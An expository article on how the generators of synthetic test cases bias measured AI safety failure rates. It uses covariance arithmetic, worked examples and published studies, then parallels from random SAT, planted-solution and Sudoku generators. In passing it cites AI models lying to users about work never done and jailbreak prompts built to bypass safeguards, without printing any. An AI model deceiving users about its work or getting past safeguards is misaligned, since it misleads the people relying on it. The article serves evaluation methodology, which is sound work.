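# How the choice of synthetic test cases biases measured AI safety rates

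## What a measured safety rate averages over

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something that its developer or the public would not want, such as giving instructions for a poison or lying to a user about work it never did. The evaluator collects a set of inputs, runs the model on them, has a person or another model grade the responses, and reports the failure rate, which is the share of responses that went wrong. AI companies publish these rates in the documents that accompany a new model, and buyers, auditors and regulators use them to compare models. The rate depends on the chosen inputs as well as the model, just as a boiling point depends on air pressure as well as the liquid. Chemists state the pressure, but evaluators often cannot say how their inputs relate to what real users send.

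### Cases, generators and two distributions

A *test case* x is one input to the model, such as a question, a long conversation, or a simulated office with an inbox and a file system. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse on one run of a test case and give full instructions on the next. The *failure probability* f(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves on a single run of x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found many queries for which it is small but above zero, including requests that the model refuses on most runs.

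The measured failure rate depends on how many times each prompt is tried. If f(x), the chance that a single try fails, is 0.01, then 392 tries produce at least one failure with probability 0.98. A published comparison of two methods of attacking a model gave one method 392 tries at each prompt and the other a single try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the two resulting percentages estimate different quantities.

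A *generator* is whatever produces the test cases, such as a random procedure, a person, a language model, a search for failures or a log of real use. It makes some cases more likely than others, and these probabilities form the *test distribution*, Q. The *target distribution*, P, gives the probability of each situation the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. These situations often come from real use, but the evaluator still has to specify which use, since a coding assistant and a homework helper get different requests.

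The *failure rate* is the average of f(x) over a stated distribution, and the safety rate is one minus it. A model therefore has a separate failure rate for each distribution:

E_Q[f] = Σ Q(x) f(x) on the test

E_P[f] = Σ P(x) f(x) under the target

E stands for expectation, the probability-weighted average, and the sum runs over all possible cases. A test estimates E_Q[f], but readers generally want E_P[f]. Averaging a benchmark's items with equal weight treats the two as the same. Equal weights would be right if the items were a random sample of the use one cares about. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) noted that benchmark items generally are not. They studied four benchmarks of ability, not safety, and found that changing the weights on the items shifted performance by as much as 10%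 and moved models by up to five places in a field of 14.

### When the generator biases the rate

The gap between the two averages has a simple form. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which the generator overproduces or underproduces case x. Suppose that Q produces only cases that are possible under P. Then Q(x) = w(x)P(x) for every case in the test, and so E_Q[f] = E_P[w f]. The average of w under P is 1, because summing P(x) times Q(x)/P(x) just adds up Q. That makes E_P[f] the same as E_P[w] times E_P[f], and subtracting it gives

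E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = E_P[w f] − E_P[w] E_P[f] = Cov_P(Q(x)/P(x), f(x)).

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A generator therefore inflates the measured failure rate when it oversamples cases the model fails on, and deflates the rate when it undersamples them.

The formula has no term for how artificial the cases look. A test full of strange, stilted prompts is unbiased if their strangeness is unrelated to failure, while a test made entirely of real conversations can be heavily biased if somebody picked them because they went badly. Because f depends on the model and w depends on the generator, the same set of cases can make one model look safer than it is and another look less safe than it is.

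The proviso about possible cases matters because if a share of the test cases has zero probability under P, the bias gains a second term. This term is that share times the difference between the model's average failure rate on the impossible cases and E_P[f]. Chouldechova and colleagues give what amounts to an example, a request for tips on using adult dating apps, from a published set of 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' usage policies. If P covers only requests that really break the policies, such a prompt has zero probability, but a grader that counts any helpful answer as a failure will still count a helpful answer to it. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

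The opposite gap is a lack of *coverage*, which occurs when Q gives zero probability to situations that matter under P. For those situations, w(x) is zero and the formula still holds, but the test yields no information about f(x), so nobody can calculate the bias from the results.

### Two models that change places

Suppose that in real use 99.9% of requests are ordinary and 0.1% are high-pressure, for example because the user is desperate or the task cannot be finished honestly. Model A almost never fails on ordinary requests but often fails on high-pressure ones. Model B fails more often than Model A on ordinary requests but less often on high-pressure ones. An evaluator who wants to see some failures builds a test with equal numbers of ordinary and high-pressure requests.

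| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, ordinary case | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure probability, high-pressure case | 20% | 5% |
| Failure rate on the half-and-half test | about 10.0% | about 2.6% |
| Failure rate in real use | about 21 per 100,000 | about 105 per 100,000 |

A fails about four times as often as B on the test, but only a fifth as often in real use. A's failure rate in real use is 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.2, or about 0.00021, and B's is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.05, or about 0.00105. The test makes high-pressure cases 500 times as common as they are in real use. This adds almost ten percentage points to A's rate and about two and a half to B's, because almost all of A's failures occur in the high-pressure cases that the generator overrepresents.

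A much milder skew would still make A score worse than B. This happens on any test where high-pressure cases make up more than about one in 150, only about seven times their real share. The scale of the example is plausible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic as counts per 100,000 turns of conversation.

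The choice of cases can reverse the order of A and B only if each fails more often than the other on some inputs. Real models do differ in this way. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports results for seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so on only 18. On 43 prompts, all three of the Gemma models, made by Google, failed and the other four models did not. A test consisting of only those 43 prompts would have given the Gemma models a failure rate of 100% and the others a rate of zero.

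A reversal like the one in the table also appears in published figures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) weights models' failures to refuse four categories of harmful request by how common each category is in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Sexual content makes up about 5.9% of WildChat, violence and extremism 0.8%, hate 0.14% and self-harm 0.05%. With the four categories weighted equally, two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, failed to refuse 14.9% and 17.1% of the requests respectively. With the WildChat weights, Opus has about 20 failures per 1,000 queries and Llama about 14. The order reverses because sexual content accounts for most of the weighted failures, and Opus refused 69% of those requests while Llama refused 80%.

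Yu and colleagues write that the reweighting preserves model rankings, but it does not for this pair. The figures of 20 and 14 are rough at best, since what WildChat's users typed under a heading may be much milder than the benchmark's requests under the same heading, but changing the weights alone reverses the order.

It is less clear how much this happens across many models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models on the prompts from five safety benchmarks and graded every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. When only the prompts changed, a model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 0.099, or roughly ten percentage points. When only the scorer changed, the figure was higher, at 0.155, though they treat that comparison as suggestive because they tested only 13 models. So the source of the test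 cases is one of at least two things that can shift a measured rate without any change in the model.

The rankings were stable at the top and bottom but less so in the middle. Across the combinations of prompts and scorers, Gemma 2 always stayed among the three safest models, while one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions. This is roughly what one would expect if the models at the extremes are better or worse than the others on nearly every kind of case. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports similar evidence from different models. The interaction between model and benchmark, meaning how much a model's standing depends on the choice of test, accounted for about 59% of the random variance in safety scores. That estimate is based on five models and four benchmarks, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

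### Sampling noise is a separate problem

An evaluator who draws n cases from Q measures a rate that varies randomly around E_Q[f]. This variation is sampling noise, and it shrinks as n grows. Bias is the difference between E_Q[f] and E_P[f], so drawing more cases from Q does not reduce it.

The noise is easiest to see when a model passes every case. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent draws without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model passes all n cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 gives an upper bound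 of 0.57%, or one in 174.

That bound is useful for common failures but weak for rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 times would pass all 520 cases 59% of the time. Model A from the table would pass 520 requests from real use about 90% of the time. Lowering the bound to Model A's true rate of 21 per 100,000 would take more than 14,000 such requests with no failures.

The draws also have to be independent, and prompts generated from templates or paraphrases are not. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation of results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

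NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. But "similar questions" still means questions like those the generator made. An evaluator can therefore generalize from a sample of Q to all of Q, but generalizing from Q to P needs a further argument, which no amount of data from Q can supply.

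If an evaluator tests model A on a million ordinary requests and no high-pressure ones, the model will fail about ten times. The 95% interval for its failure rate is then roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000, but the true rate in real use is 21 per 100,000. Testing another million ordinary requests would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

Kaur notes that without some assumption linking P to Q, a perfect result on Q sets no upper limit on the failure rate under P, because the failures might all lie in a region where test cases almost never fall and real users' inputs almost always do. When Q covers that region and both distributions are known, an evaluator can correct the skew by multiplying each result by its *importance weight* P(x)/Q(x), the inverse of w.

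Some evidence suggests that the regions differ. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a public log of chatbot use. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But this comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may well resemble what real attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that could be used to check this.

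### How often, and whether at all

The half-and-half test can still be a good test, depending on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator may want to estimate how often a failure will occur, or to find out whether it can occur and what it looks like. Williams and colleagues describe these as intertwined goals of the evaluations that companies run before a release, and say that many of those evaluations draw on a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs: handmade prompts, invented scenarios, and examples chosen because they tend to produce failures.

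The distortion is intentional when a test is meant to find failures. An evaluator would need almost 4,800 requests on average to see model A fail once when sampling from real use, but only ten on the half-and-half test. The evaluator can then study the failure, and the developer can try to fix it, without either knowing the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar exception for red teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its weaknesses. Red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", and their objections to comparing success rates do not apply to that use.

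Whether a failure is possible at all matters more as a model's use grows. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million requests happens about a hundred times a day. For the gravest harms, such as a model giving working instructions for a chemical weapon, even one occurrence may be too many. A developer then learns more from a test designed to find the failure than from a modest sample of ordinary traffic, which will very probably contain no examples of it.

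The hit rate of a search for failures is misleading when it is reported as a frequency or used to rank models. A's score of 10% on the half-and-half test is good evidence that A can fail under pressure, but it is nearly 500 times too high as an estimate of how often A's users will meet a failure.

### Where evaluators get their cases

Generators differ in how much anyone can know about their Q. A uniform random generator, such as a program that assembles random logic problems, is equally likely to produce any object of a defined kind, so its Q is known exactly. Human-written cases come from researchers or paid workers who imagine what a user might ask. Model-written cases come from a language model and usually pass through an automatic filter. Mined cases are chosen because some model failed on them. Replayed cases take the opening of a real conversation and have a new model write the next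 reply, which keeps Q close to P and gives the model fewer hints that it is being tested.

The best census of these sources for AI safety is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Researchers built 112 of them purely for evaluation. People wrote 70 of the datasets by hand, and the writers were mostly the researchers publishing the dataset. Another 26 use templates, which are sentences with slots that a program fills in every combination. One dataset on bias combines 26 templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce some 460,000 test cases, so all of those cases share 26 sentence structures.

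Language models now write some of the test cases. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of model-written prompts or questions, most often from some version of GPT-3.5, and many more use a model to expand a small set that people wrote. Datasets also reuse more of each other's items than before, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones. A skew in one popular dataset can therefore reappear in several others, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be.

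Very few of the datasets contain natural exchanges between users and models. Röttger and colleagues count this among the field's main shortcomings, along with the dominance of English, which is the only language in 113 of the 144 datasets. They doubt that templates and model-written prompts can reproduce the messiness of real use. They also point to the growing number of datasets built around jailbreaks, which are elaborate prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. These prompts may represent skilled attackers fairly well, but they leave out vulnerable users who mean no harm and may be harmed themselves. For a developer worried about those users, jailbreak prompts are drawn from the wrong distribution P.

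The review's count stops at the end of 2024, but a later survey of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues gives little sign that the pattern has changed. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only risks that the evaluators defined in advance, and 79% report mainly the proportion of cases passed or failed, a number whose meaning depends on Q.

Outsiders cannot inspect Q for many commercial models. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024 and found that 16 came with safety results. For 11 of those 16, the developer had used undisclosed test data.

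## Random satisfiability problems

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied programs that solve logic problems by running them on randomly generated problems, and an early result made a slow method look fast. Here f(x) is the time a program takes on problem x instead of a measure of misbehaviour, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Clauses and backtracking

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula has n variables, each true or false, and an *assignment* gives every variable a value. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, so n variables give 2n literals. A *clause* joins literals with "or", so it is true when at least one of them is true. The formula joins its clauses with "and", so a solution is an assignment that makes every clause true.

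For example, the clauses (a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c) have a solution in which a and c are true and b is false. Adding (not a or b) and (a or not b) forces a and b to be equal, which leaves no solution. Checking every assignment is easy with three variables, but 100 variables have about 10^30 assignments, and no known method is fast on every formula.

DPLL, the classic method of systematic search, is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. It gives the variables values one at a time. After each choice, it deletes the clauses that are now true and the literals that are now false. If a clause has only one literal left, DPLL makes that literal true, because nothing else can satisfy the clause. If a variable appears only negated or only unnegated, DPLL gives it the value that satisfies every clause containing it.

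When neither rule applies, DPLL picks a variable, tries one value and continues. If a clause has no literals left, the attempt has failed, and DPLL goes back to an earlier choice and tries the other value. It stops when no clauses remain, which means it has found a solution, or when it has no values left to try, which proves that none exists. Its work grows with the number of *branches*, the separate lines of search it follows to their end.

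### Goldberg's average

In 1979 Goldberg published an analysis of DPLL's average running time. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, knew of no earlier average-case study of SAT. Goldberg's generator builds m clauses over n variables, including each of the 2n literals in each clause with a fixed probability p. On these formulas DPLL's average running time grows no faster than mn², whereas the worst cases of SAT seem to need exponential time.

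Franco and Paull showed in 1983 that the distribution of formulas was responsible, not any strength of DPLL. On formulas from the same generator, a constant number of random guesses finds a solution with probability tending to 1 as n grows.

Any assignment makes exactly n of the 2n literals true, one for each variable. A clause is false under that assignment only if the generator left out all n of the true literals, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. With n = 100 and p = 0.1, this is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. A formula with 400 such clauses has about 0.01 false clauses on average, so a blind guess solves it about 99% of the time.

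The formulas are easy because the clauses are long. With these settings a clause has 20 literals on average, and a guess satisfies the clause if any one of them is true. If each clause had three literals on three different variables, a random guess would falsify each one with probability 1/8. About 50 of the 400 clauses would be false, and the chance of satisfying them all would be (7/8)^400, which is below 10^−23.

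Lowering p shortens the clauses but makes the formulas easy for a different reason. With p = 0.015, clauses average three literals, and about 5% have none. A formula of 400 clauses then contains about 19 empty ones, and a single empty clause makes it unsatisfiable, so DPLL can give the right answer without searching. Cook and Mitchell report that by 1997 theorists had methods that were fast on average for nearly all settings of this generator. The exceptions were roughly the settings where the average clause length is a little below the natural logarithm of m, which is about 6 for 400 clauses.

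Franco and Paull had in effect used random guessing as a baseline. When random guessing does about as well as the method under study, good performance on those cases is no evidence that the method is good. Experimenters were slow to recognize this. According to Cook and Mitchell, most published experiments had used formulas from the easy region, some with thousands of variables that a program could solve by backtracking only two or three times.

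### Random 3-SAT

*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that a random generator can produce hard formulas if the distribution and its settings are right. Its main change was to fix clause length. In *random 3-SAT*, the generator picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. No clause is empty, and none is so long that a random assignment would almost surely satisfy it.

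The generator's one important setting is the number of clauses per variable. This ratio is a control parameter, like the degree of pressure in some simulated workplace tests of AI models. Cook and Mitchell plot the results for formulas with 50 variables. Below about three clauses per variable, DPLL solves most formulas very quickly. Above about six, the formulas are moderately harder. In between, the median number of steps rises to a high peak, and the share of satisfiable formulas falls from nearly all to nearly none. The peak is close to the ratio at which half the formulas have a solution.

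This easy-hard-easy pattern depends on how soon DPLL reaches a solution or a contradiction. With few clauses, a formula has many solutions and DPLL soon finds one. With many clauses, almost any early choice leads to a contradiction within a few steps, and DPLL can give up on that branch. Near the middle, solutions are rare or absent, but DPLL may not detect a wrong choice until it has set many more variables.

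The peak gets steeper as formulas grow. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements by Crawford and Auton, whose refined version of DPLL took time that grew with the number of variables n, roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the peak and 2^(n/68) at higher ratios. Adding about 20 variables therefore doubles the running time near the peak, while doubling it at higher ratios takes about 68.

The same general shape appears with other complete search methods and with longer clauses, but its position depends on details of the generator. When Bayardo and Schrag generated formulas in which every literal occurs equally often, the transition moved from about 4.3 clauses per variable to about 3.6. The formulas there were significantly harder for DPLL than ordinary random 3-SAT formulas at their own transition. A ratio of 4.3 therefore doesn't identify a hard test unless the rule used to generate the clauses is also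 specified.

### Where the threshold lies

A short calculation shows why satisfiable formulas must run out. Suppose there are c clauses per variable, so cn clauses in all. A given assignment satisfies a random three-literal clause with probability 7/8, and the whole formula with probability (7/8)^(cn). There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n (7/8)^(cn) = [2 (7/8)^c]^n.

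If the number in square brackets is below 1, the expected number of solutions shrinks to zero as n grows. The chance that a formula has a solution cannot exceed this expected number, so it goes to zero too. The bracketed number equals 1 when c = ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19. Above that ratio, almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable.

The real drop comes earlier, near 4.27, because the expected number is an average that a few formulas can dominate. At c = 4.6 and n = 1,000, the expected number of solutions is about 10^34, yet almost every formula has none and a tiny minority have enormous numbers of them. Mathematicians had lowered the upper bound to 4.598 by 1997, first by counting only solutions that stop working when any one variable changes from false to true, and then by refining that idea. The best lower bound at that time was 3.003.

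Proving that the drop happens at one fixed ratio took much longer. Friedgut proved that the drop becomes arbitrarily sharp as n grows, but the theorem, as stated in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), allows the location to depend on n. Ding, Sly and Sun then proved that the location converges to a fixed ratio when clauses are long enough. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (2025) reports that, as of June 2025, the exact threshold was still known only for clauses of two literals and for clauses longer than some large, unspecified length.

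Carenini closed that gap in 2026 by proving the conjecture for every clause length, and an internal OpenAI model produced another proof shortly afterwards. Gamarnik rewrote the OpenAI proof for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026). *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) also identifies the threshold with the solution of an equation from statistical physics. Physicists had used related methods in 2006 to calculate a threshold of about 4.267 for 3-SAT.

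The generator of random formulas is one of the best understood sources of test cases, and theorems describe how the formulas change as the control parameter changes. Experimenters still drew wrong conclusions from random formulas in several ways.

### Very hard formulas in the easy region

The easy-hard-easy curve usually plots medians, which don't show how hard the hardest cases are. In *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, Gent and Walsh (1994) ran a simplified version of DPLL on 100,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables at each of two ratios, one in the easy region and one in the hard region.

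| | 2.0 clauses per variable | 4.3 clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Share satisfiable | 100% | 56.6% |
| Median branches | 1 | 125 |
| Mean branches | 2.34 | 146 |
| Standard deviation | 313 | 124 |
| Worst case | 98,996 | 1,670 |

The worst formula in the easy region took nearly 60 times as many branches as the worst in the hard region. It was the only one of the 100,000 formulas at that ratio to need more than 1,000 branches, and it accounts for about 42% of the mean and almost all of the standard deviation. An experimenter who tested 1,000 formulas would have had a 99% chance of missing it.

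Such formulas are more common in a variant of Goldberg's generator that replaces clauses of fewer than two literals. With 150 variables and 1,000 formulas at each ratio, the highest mean was 1,009 branches, at a ratio where 99.7% of the formulas were satisfiable. One formula took 981,018 branches, and without it the mean would have been about 28.

In *Easy problems are sometimes hard* (1994), Gent and Walsh looked for the cause. They took a satisfiable formula with 100 variables on which the simplified DPLL needed 350,163,776 branches, about a week of computing. The program's first choice of value left a smaller formula with no solution, and the program spent all but one of its branches proving that. Gent and Walsh then shuffled the order of the clauses and literals and renamed the variables, without changing the formula's logic. On more than half of these shuffled versions, the program found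 a solution on its first branch.

So a formula's difficulty depended on the program and the order of search, just as one language model can fail on a prompt that another handles. Cook and Mitchell note that improved forms of backtracking seem to handle many of these hard cases. But in Gent and Walsh's tests, a better rule for choosing variables did not eliminate them. At 250 variables, their worst formula in the mostly satisfiable region took 907,614 branches, compared with 576 at the ratio where the median was highest.

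Rare cases also make it hard to locate the peak of the mean. In *The satisfiability constraint gap* (1996), Gent and Walsh used the Goldberg variant with 100 variables. With 1,000 formulas at each ratio, the highest mean was 62.5 branches, at 2.4 clauses per variable. With 100,000 formulas, it was 35.0 branches, at 3.6 clauses per variable, which is close to the peak of the median, so the first peak was largely sampling noise. However, Gent and Walsh expect rare cases to dominate the mean at larger sizes, which would move the peak back into the mostly satisfiable region.

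### Formulas with a planted solution

Some SAT programs start from a random assignment and change variables one at a time until every clause is true. In the 1990s the best known of these, WalkSAT, could solve formulas near the threshold with 2,000 variables, while DPLL was too slow to be practical on many formulas with more than about 400. But these programs never prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so when one fails, the experimenter cannot tell whether it missed a solution or none existed. A fair test therefore needs formulas that are known to have solutions.

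The obvious generator of satisfiable formulas picks a hidden assignment A and discards every random clause that A does not satisfy. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005), in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, found that the resulting formulas are much too easy to solve. A clause's three variables can be negated in eight patterns, and the generator excludes only the one in which all three literals disagree with A. The other seven patterns contain 21 literals, of which 12 agree with A. A literal therefore agrees with A 4/7 of the time, as Jia, Moore and Strain (2007) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*. With enough clauses, a majority vote over each variable's occurrences comes close to revealing A.

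The bias can also be written exactly in terms of Q and P. Let P be the distribution in which every satisfiable formula of a given size is equally likely. The planting generator starts from a solution chosen uniformly at random and can reach a formula from any of that formula's solutions, so its probability Q(x) of producing a formula x is proportional to the number of solutions x has. A formula with 1,000 solutions appears 1,000 times as often as a formula with one. Formulas with many solutions tend to be easier, so Q(x)/P(x) is negatively correlated with running time and, by the covariance formula, the measured average is too low.

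To fix this, Achlioptas and colleagues proposed hiding both A and its opposite, the assignment that reverses every value. The generator then also forbids the pattern in which all three literals agree with A. The remaining six patterns contain 18 literals, nine of which agree with A, so a majority vote reveals nothing about A.

The effect of the repair depended on the program:

- zChaff, a program in the DPLL family, made between 100 and 100,000 times fewer decisions on formulas with one planted solution than on ordinary random formulas. With two opposite solutions the difference almost disappeared.
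- Satz, another DPLL program, took similar numbers of branches on all three kinds, within a factor of five. It always tries "false" first, so it ignores the hint that the literals give.
- Survey Propagation, a method from statistical physics, solved formulas with one planted solution up to about 5.6 clauses per variable and formulas with two up to about 4.8. On ordinary formulas, Jia and colleagues put its limit at 4.25.

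Planting one solution would therefore make zChaff look far better relative to Satz than it does on ordinary random formulas. Similarly, a safety test could lower one model's measured failure rate without changing another's.

Jia and colleagues note that WalkSAT still solves the two-solution formulas in polynomial time, because once a few variables happen to agree with one hidden solution, neighbouring variables tend to agree with it too. Their alternative hides a single solution and makes clauses rarer the more literals agree with it, giving a clause with t agreeing literals a weight of q^t. At q = 0.618, literals agree and disagree equally often. Below that value, most literals disagree with the solution, and Jia and colleagues call the formulas deceptive.

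In their experiments, WalkSAT took exponential time even on the balanced formulas. With q = 0.4 and more than about five clauses per variable, it could not practically solve formulas of only 200 variables. The choice of q can make the same program look excellent or useless, even though every formula in the test has a solution. Balancing the literals removes one clue that programs were exploiting, but it may leave others, and it does not make all satisfiable formulas equally likely.

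### Three ways to make a Sudoku

A Sudoku puzzle is also a constraint problem, and its fixed size allows a more exact measurement of generator bias. In *Unbiased Statistics of a Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, Berthier (2011) wanted to estimate the average difficulty of all minimal puzzles. A puzzle is minimal if it has exactly one solution and removing any clue would allow more. Deleting each cell of a random completed grid with probability one half, and keeping the result only if it is minimal, would give an unbiased sample, but this almost never yields a valid puzzle.

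Berthier compared three working generators. The bottom-up generator adds random clues to an empty grid until the puzzle is minimal, taking back any clue that leaves no solution. The top-down generator removes random clues from a completed grid. If a removal creates a second solution, it puts that clue back and tries another. Berthier's controlled-bias generator also removes clues, but when a second solution appears, it discards the grid and starts again. It goes through about 250,000 grids for each puzzle it produces.

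Berthier rated difficulty by the length of the longest chain of inference a solver needs, giving zero to puzzles that need only elementary steps. SER, a separate rating that matches players' sense of difficulty, gave the same order.

| | Bottom-up | Top-down | Controlled-bias | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of clues | 23.87 | 24.38 | 25.67 | 26.58 |
| Mean difficulty (chain length) | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 2.45 |
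| Mean difficulty (SER) | 3.50 | 3.77 | 4.29 | 4.73 |
| Share of puzzles rated zero | 46.3% | 41.8% | 35.1% | 29.2% |

The bottom-up generator understates mean difficulty by about 27%. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap, since each of the first two samples contains a million puzzles. The general shape of the difficulty distribution was more stable than its mean, and the two most common ratings were zero and three under every generator.

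Throwing the grid away makes it possible to calculate the bias, and so to fill in the last column. Random deletions from a completed grid reach any given minimal puzzle with n clues with probability 1 divided by the number of ways to choose n cells out of 81, because every larger puzzle on the way has a single solution and so nothing stops the deletions early. Any given puzzle with n + 1 clues is therefore (n + 1)/(81 − n) times as likely to appear as any given puzzle with n. Multiplying these ratios shows that any given 24-clue puzzle is about 61 times as likely to appear as any given 30-clue puzzle.

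Berthier corrects for this with importance weights, so a 30-clue puzzle counts 61 times as much as a 24-clue puzzle. This correction is not possible for the other two generators, because their backtracking makes the probability of each puzzle too complicated to work out. The corrected figures depend heavily on rare puzzles, so Berthier drew almost six million puzzles.

The number of clues is only weakly related to difficulty, with a correlation of 0.12 in the top-down sample, but the bias is still large because the generators skew the number of clues so strongly. A linear estimate from that correlation accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 0.5-point gap in chain length between the top-down sample and the corrected mean, and the rest presumably comes from other differences between the puzzles. An evaluator who only matched the top-down sample to the right number of clues could well leave some of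 the bias in place.

### Random formulas and real ones

All these corrections move Q towards a chosen mathematical population, such as all satisfiable formulas or all minimal Sudokus. But users of SAT programs mostly have formulas from chip verification, planning or software configuration. The clauses in those formulas are not drawn uniformly at random, and neither are voters' preferences.

Achlioptas and colleagues write that real problems are arguably the best benchmarks, but that such problems are scarce and a program tuned to one industry's formulas may do badly on another's. They also report that competitions between programs had shown "a fairly direct correlation" between performance on real problems and on hard random ones. That correlation supports using random formulas to rank programs, but it is much weaker support for using them to predict how long a program will take on a customer's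 problem.

In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) studied seven programs that are supposed to return each solution of a formula with equal probability. Engineers use such programs to pick software configurations for testing. Programs that failed on synthetic formulas were also likely to fail on formulas from real software, but passing on the synthetic formulas did not mean that a program would pass on the real ones.

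### Language models on random 3-SAT

Researchers have recently used random 3-SAT problems, whose answers a conventional program can check, to test language models' reasoning. The choice of ratio affects the models' scores at least as much as it affects DPLL's running time, but partly for a different reason.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on formulas with at most ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. One version presented each formula as a restaurant order, in which every diner likes some dishes, dislikes others and needs at least one wish met. The model had to find an order that suited everyone or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning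 first, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones, so it was ahead of them regardless of the ratio.

Every model except R1 was more accurate on formulas that a larger share of assignments satisfied. A test built by planting solutions would probably have overstated their accuracy too, because planting overproduces those formulas.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, got a differently shaped curve using larger formulas. They tested 12 models on 75-variable formulas, 320 at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, and scored whether the model correctly called each formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

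| Clauses per variable | Correct answer | Accuracy of most models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Satisfiable for all formulas | High, often near 100% | o1 was lower |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | Mixed, around the threshold | Falling | GPT-5 and o1 were better at spotting unsatisfiable formulas |
| 5.0 to 5.5 | Unsatisfiable for nearly all | Close to zero | GPT-5 and o1 stayed well above the rest |

Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, whatever the ratio of clauses to variables. The accuracy of a model that always gives this answer equals the share of formulas that are satisfiable, which falls sharply as the ratio crosses the satisfiability threshold. An evaluator could therefore give such a model almost any score by choosing the ratio. The ratio also affects the ranking, as o1 scored below most of the other models at 3.5 and above most of them at 5.0.

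The curves in the two studies may differ because the models default to different answers. In Hazra and colleagues' test, the models' accuracy recovered at high ratios, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate long inputs with unsatisfiable formulas. That shortcut raises accuracy at high ratios, whereas a habit of answering "satisfiable" raises it at low ones. The studies also differ in formula size, wording and task, so the cause is uncertain. The newest model in either main comparison is GPT-5, from 2025, so the scores are out of date as a measure of current AI.

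To fix this, Zhang and colleagues tested formulas in pairs. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with one small edit, such as negating a literal or deleting a clause. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both formulas right, so one that always answers "satisfiable" has 50% accuracy but a paired score of zero. On formulas with 25 or more variables, models not built for extended reasoning typically scored below 20% on pairs, while their ordinary accuracy stayed near 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables.

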